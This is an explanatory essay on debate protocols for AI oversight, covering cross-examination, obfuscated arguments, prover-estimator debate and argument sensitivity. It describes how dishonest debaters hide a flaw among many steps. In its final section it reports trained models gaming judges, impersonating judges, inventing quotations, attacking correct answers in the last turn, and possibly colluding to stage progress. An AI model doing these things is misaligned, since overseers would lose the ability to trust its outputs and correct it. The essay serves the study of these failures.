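The team responded by adding structure. In each round, both debaters gave two to four supporting claims in at most 250 characters, then objected to parts of the other's argument. They could concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round dealt with just one of the challenged objections. The judge decided the whole debate on the last round, which was supposed to address a narrow point.

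Short statements gave dishonest debaters another way out, because they could later claim to have meant whatever suited them. The team therefore added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from the moment when the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so a dishonest debater must settle every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself. In the reservoir debate, System B could ask a copy of System A, taken just after A1, when the algae in the treated reservoir began to decline. (Nobody can copy a person, so the team devised substitutes, such as debates between teams of two.)

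### A flaw that nobody can find

These rules still assume that an honest debater can point to what is wrong. Barnes and colleagues noticed that a dishonest debater could make a very large argument with a small flaw in it. An opponent who knew the conclusion was false but couldn't find the flaw would lose.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from mathematics. A dishonest debater says that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. The debater divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each one contains no factor. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number is not prime without finding its factors, so both know that one of these claims must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which is so hard that RSA encryption relies on the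 difficulty.

A debater can build something similar in ordinary language. To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a statement P that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "P" and "if P, then F". In the logician's sense of "if", the second claim is false only when P is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and which one depends on whether P is true. An opponent who doesn't know that can't tell which claim is false. The debater can split each of the two claims again in much the same way, and after seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of them false.

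By 2020, the project had produced obfuscated arguments for every physics question it was studying. The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so some of the arguments may have been easier to refute than they seemed. Still, the debaters had started using obfuscated arguments while trying to win, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suspect that AI debaters would tend to do the same.

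Telling the judge to distrust long arguments doesn't solve the problem, because many true conclusions also need long arguments. A dishonest opponent can always respond to one by saying, "One of these steps is wrong, but I don't know which," and an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has to say the same thing.

### One flaw in a hundred steps

Suppose System A opened the reservoir debate with a 100-step calculation of how the treatment spread through the water and killed the algae. The conclusion depends on every step, and exactly one step is false. Neither system knows which, and each step is equally likely to be the false one. System B may challenge one step, and the judge then checks it.

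The challenged step holds with probability 99%, although the argument as a whole certainly fails. Checking more steps helps slowly. If the judge began by thinking that a flawless argument and one with a single flaw were equally likely, then after k different steps have passed, the probability that the argument is flawless is

1 / (2 − k/100).

This is 50.3% after one step, 66.7% after 50 and 90.9% after 90. The next table compares what a scorer would record for the two kinds of argument when System B makes a single challenge.

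| What the scorer records | One hidden flaw | No flaw |
|---|---|---|
| New claims from System A | 100 | 100 |
| Main claim still stands after the challenge | 99% of debates | 100% of debates |
| System A correctly answers the question about the challenged step | 99% of debates | 100% of debates |

Both cases score very high on novelty because every step is a new claim. System B's honest reply, that one of the steps must be false, adds only one claim, and repeating it would score as badly as A2.

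If the annotator doesn't count that reply as an attack because it has no specific target, the main claim stands. If the annotator does count it, the main claim falls, but so would the conclusion of every long, honest argument that met the same objection.

Grading the strength of arguments can make a debate's score even more misleading. If a program records the steps as 100 separate supports with base scores of 0.5, DF-QuAD raises the main claim's score from 0.5 to almost exactly 1. The formula treats each step as an independent reason that strengthens the claim, but the claim needs all of them.

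Coverage has a similar weakness. System A can give a specific, relevant answer to a question about any step, and 99 of its 100 answers would be true. Measuring the judge's accuracy over many debates would reveal the problem, but only on questions with an answer key.

### Prover-estimator debate

One solution is to make debaters write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge it. But this removes the advantage of debate, which was supposed to let the judge look at only a small part of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the second debater's task. The first debater, the prover, defends an answer. The second, the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities and doesn't have to find the flaw.

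1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
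5. In the last round, a human judge checks the claim that remains.

In each round, the prover gains if it correctly predicted the direction of the estimator's error and loses if it was wrong. The amount depends on the gap between the estimator's earlier probability and what its new probabilities imply. In the last round, the human judgment replaces the new probabilities.

With the 100-step argument, the estimator can assign each step a 99% probability of being true and also judge that exactly one step is false. These judgments are consistent, and together they imply that the conclusion fails. The prover gains almost nothing from obfuscation, because it benefits only if it finds a step where the estimator is badly wrong. It will almost certainly pick a true step, where the estimator is off by only 0.01. If the prover hides the flaw in another 100 steps at the next level, the error shrinks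 to 0.0001.

The same method could let a dishonest estimator defeat a true argument. If all 100 steps were true, it could still say that one of them was false, and it would be off by only 0.01 on each. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρε,

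however the errors in the subclaims are related to one another.

For example, suppose a debater claims that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or one sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. If those errors could be anywhere among the favourable studies, each study would need a 25% chance of being wrong for the majority to be certain to change, so ρ is 4. In the 100-step argument, a 1% chance of error in each step is enough to make the conclusion certain to fail, so ρ is 100.

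The protocol has two main guarantees. An honest prover who knows the answers and has a stable argument can win against any estimator, with an expected payoff of at least

1 / ρ<sup>d+1</sup>,

where d is the number of rounds. Against any particular prover, some estimator with moderately more computing power can hold the prover's average payoff to that amount times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error. A prover that often lies therefore earns less. This second guarantee doesn't need stability, so the protocol rejects some true arguments in order to be safe against false ones.

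The guarantees hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator's strategy depends on the prover's, and the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in a round, so a 100-step argument would have to proceed in small stages. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof.

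There is little evidence yet on whether models can learn to play this way. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative behaviour instead of reaching the truthful equilibrium. Guan and Hou argue that model size was not the only cause. But the models had only about one billion parameters each and may have been too weak to play either role well, so I would not take the result as strong evidence against the protocol.

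### Objecting to the shape of the argument

A later protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, removes some of these limits. The first debater, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the second debater, Bob, shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim.

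Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a statistical assumption. If she says 50 papers support it, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob can object to the argument without reading any of them. If she says two thirds support it but most don't, then about a quarter of the papers she counted don't support it. Bob can check one of those she counted at random, with about a one-in-four chance of catching her.

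If the sensitivity is ρ at each of d levels, one run catches a false answer with probability at least ρ<sup>−d</sup>. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, that is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs would be enough to catch a false answer 95% of the time. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean checking about 970,000 claims.

Bob never needs to know which subclaim is false. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every individual question. But the protocol doesn't make sensitive arguments easier to judge. If the limit on sensitivity were 10, System A would lose even if its 100-step calculation had no flaw. If the limit were 100, one run would have only a 1% chance of catching a flaw.

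The inventors also prove that no protocol can use substantially fewer checks if it can only ask for human judgments and can't examine how people reach them, so some true conclusions may remain out of reach. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims, since a proof usually depends on every step.

### Sensitivity as part of a score

A scorer could record the sensitivity of the main argument alongside the standing of its conclusion. System B's case in the reservoir debate uses three premises: the 38% fall, the start of the decline in mid-May, and the assumption that the two reservoirs are otherwise alike. If the conclusion needs all three, the argument's sensitivity is 3. System A's 100-step argument has a sensitivity of 100. Both conclusions might stand at the end of their debates, but a reader would know that System A's depends on far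 more steps being correct.

To calculate sensitivity, the scorer has to know how the premises combine. If System B had cited five untreated reservoirs and needed all five comparisons to hold, the sensitivity would be 5. If any three were enough, it would be 5/3. An ordinary argument graph would show five supporting arrows in both cases, so the annotator would have to add whether the supports work separately or only together.

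Low sensitivity alone doesn't make an argument good. A bare assertion such as "our calculation shows that the treatment worked" has a sensitivity of 1, the lowest possible value for an argument that can fail. System A could hide all 100 steps behind that sentence. Under the rules of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob could pursue the claim, and System A would have to reveal the sensitive argument behind it. Someone scoring a finished transcript can't pursue claims, so a low figure is informative only if the remaining premises are simple enough to check.

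### When the score becomes the target

So far, the debaters have been trying to persuade a judge, and their progress scores have not affected their rewards. If developers reward debaters for a high progress score, the debaters can learn to produce whatever the score counts. Training against model judges gives some evidence of how this can go wrong.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models against a judge that had no reference answers. On school mathematics problems, the share of answers the judge passed rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at 0.20. Zhou detected the gap by comparing the answers with a key the judge never saw.

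Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model to solve harder mathematics problems without a critic. The model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. Reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's responses became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

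Training the solver together with a critic reduced the problem. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came directly from the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of declining. This matters more in practice than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic's arguments improved less than the solver's answers. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It conceded often at the start of training and rarely at the end, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem.

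With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal made the solver more aggressive too, with capital letters and accusations against the critic. Yet the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy held up better than without the rebuttal. These debates would have scored lower on a measure of progress based on the debaters' behavior. If progress were measured by counting objections and replies, invented quotations and the denials that followed would have raised the score.

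Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent 2026 project that also trained debaters by reinforcement learning. In that project, copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed and criticised solutions to competition mathematics problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged them. Each training step used 512 debates. In one version the critic spoke once, and in the other the solver replied and the critic spoke again. For comparison, the researchers trained one solver without a critic and another on the correct answers.

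Solutions became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both forms of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the correct answers. But in the longer version, the judge became much less accurate after about 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn solutions in strong language whatever their quality. It would first agree that a solution was correct, then attack it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A scorer who counted concessions as progress would have given the critic credit for that initial agreement.

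The reported runs used one random seed, and the researchers had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and they think this is why the other team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The results are good evidence that a solver's answers can improve while the critic's arguments become less honest. They don't show how often this happens, or what would happen with questions that have no checkable answer.

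Neither project rewarded debaters for a progress score, and doing so could create a further problem. Only one side can win an ordinary oversight debate, but a progress score is given to the whole transcript. If both debaters are rewarded for it, they benefit from staging progress together. System B could ask whether the laboratory had labelled its samples correctly, System A could say that it had, and both would get credit for an objection raised and answered. They could continue with similar exchanges until the debate ended without mentioning the second reservoir.

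Even selecting among finished answers can favour convincing but wrong ones. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating 50 solutions to each problem and favouring those that a judge rated highest. On programming problems, stronger selection made solutions more likely to convince the judge and less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this effect, but letting the solver think for longer instead did not. Selecting for more persuasive critiques made no clear difference to accuracy.

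Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in early trials that fixed critics did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. The two findings may be compatible, because selection can only choose among answers a model already produces, while long training can teach the model new ways to get past a fixed critic. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main experiments, too few to detect a small benefit from better critiques.

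In some of Arcadia Alignment's tests, picking the best of ten solutions was enough to raise the judge's approval while lowering accuracy. A developer who tries ten debate prompts and keeps the one with the highest progress score is making the same kind of selection, even if no model trains on the score. To check for this, the developer could keep some questions with known answers out of the selection and see whether the winning prompt also leads to more correct verdicts on them.
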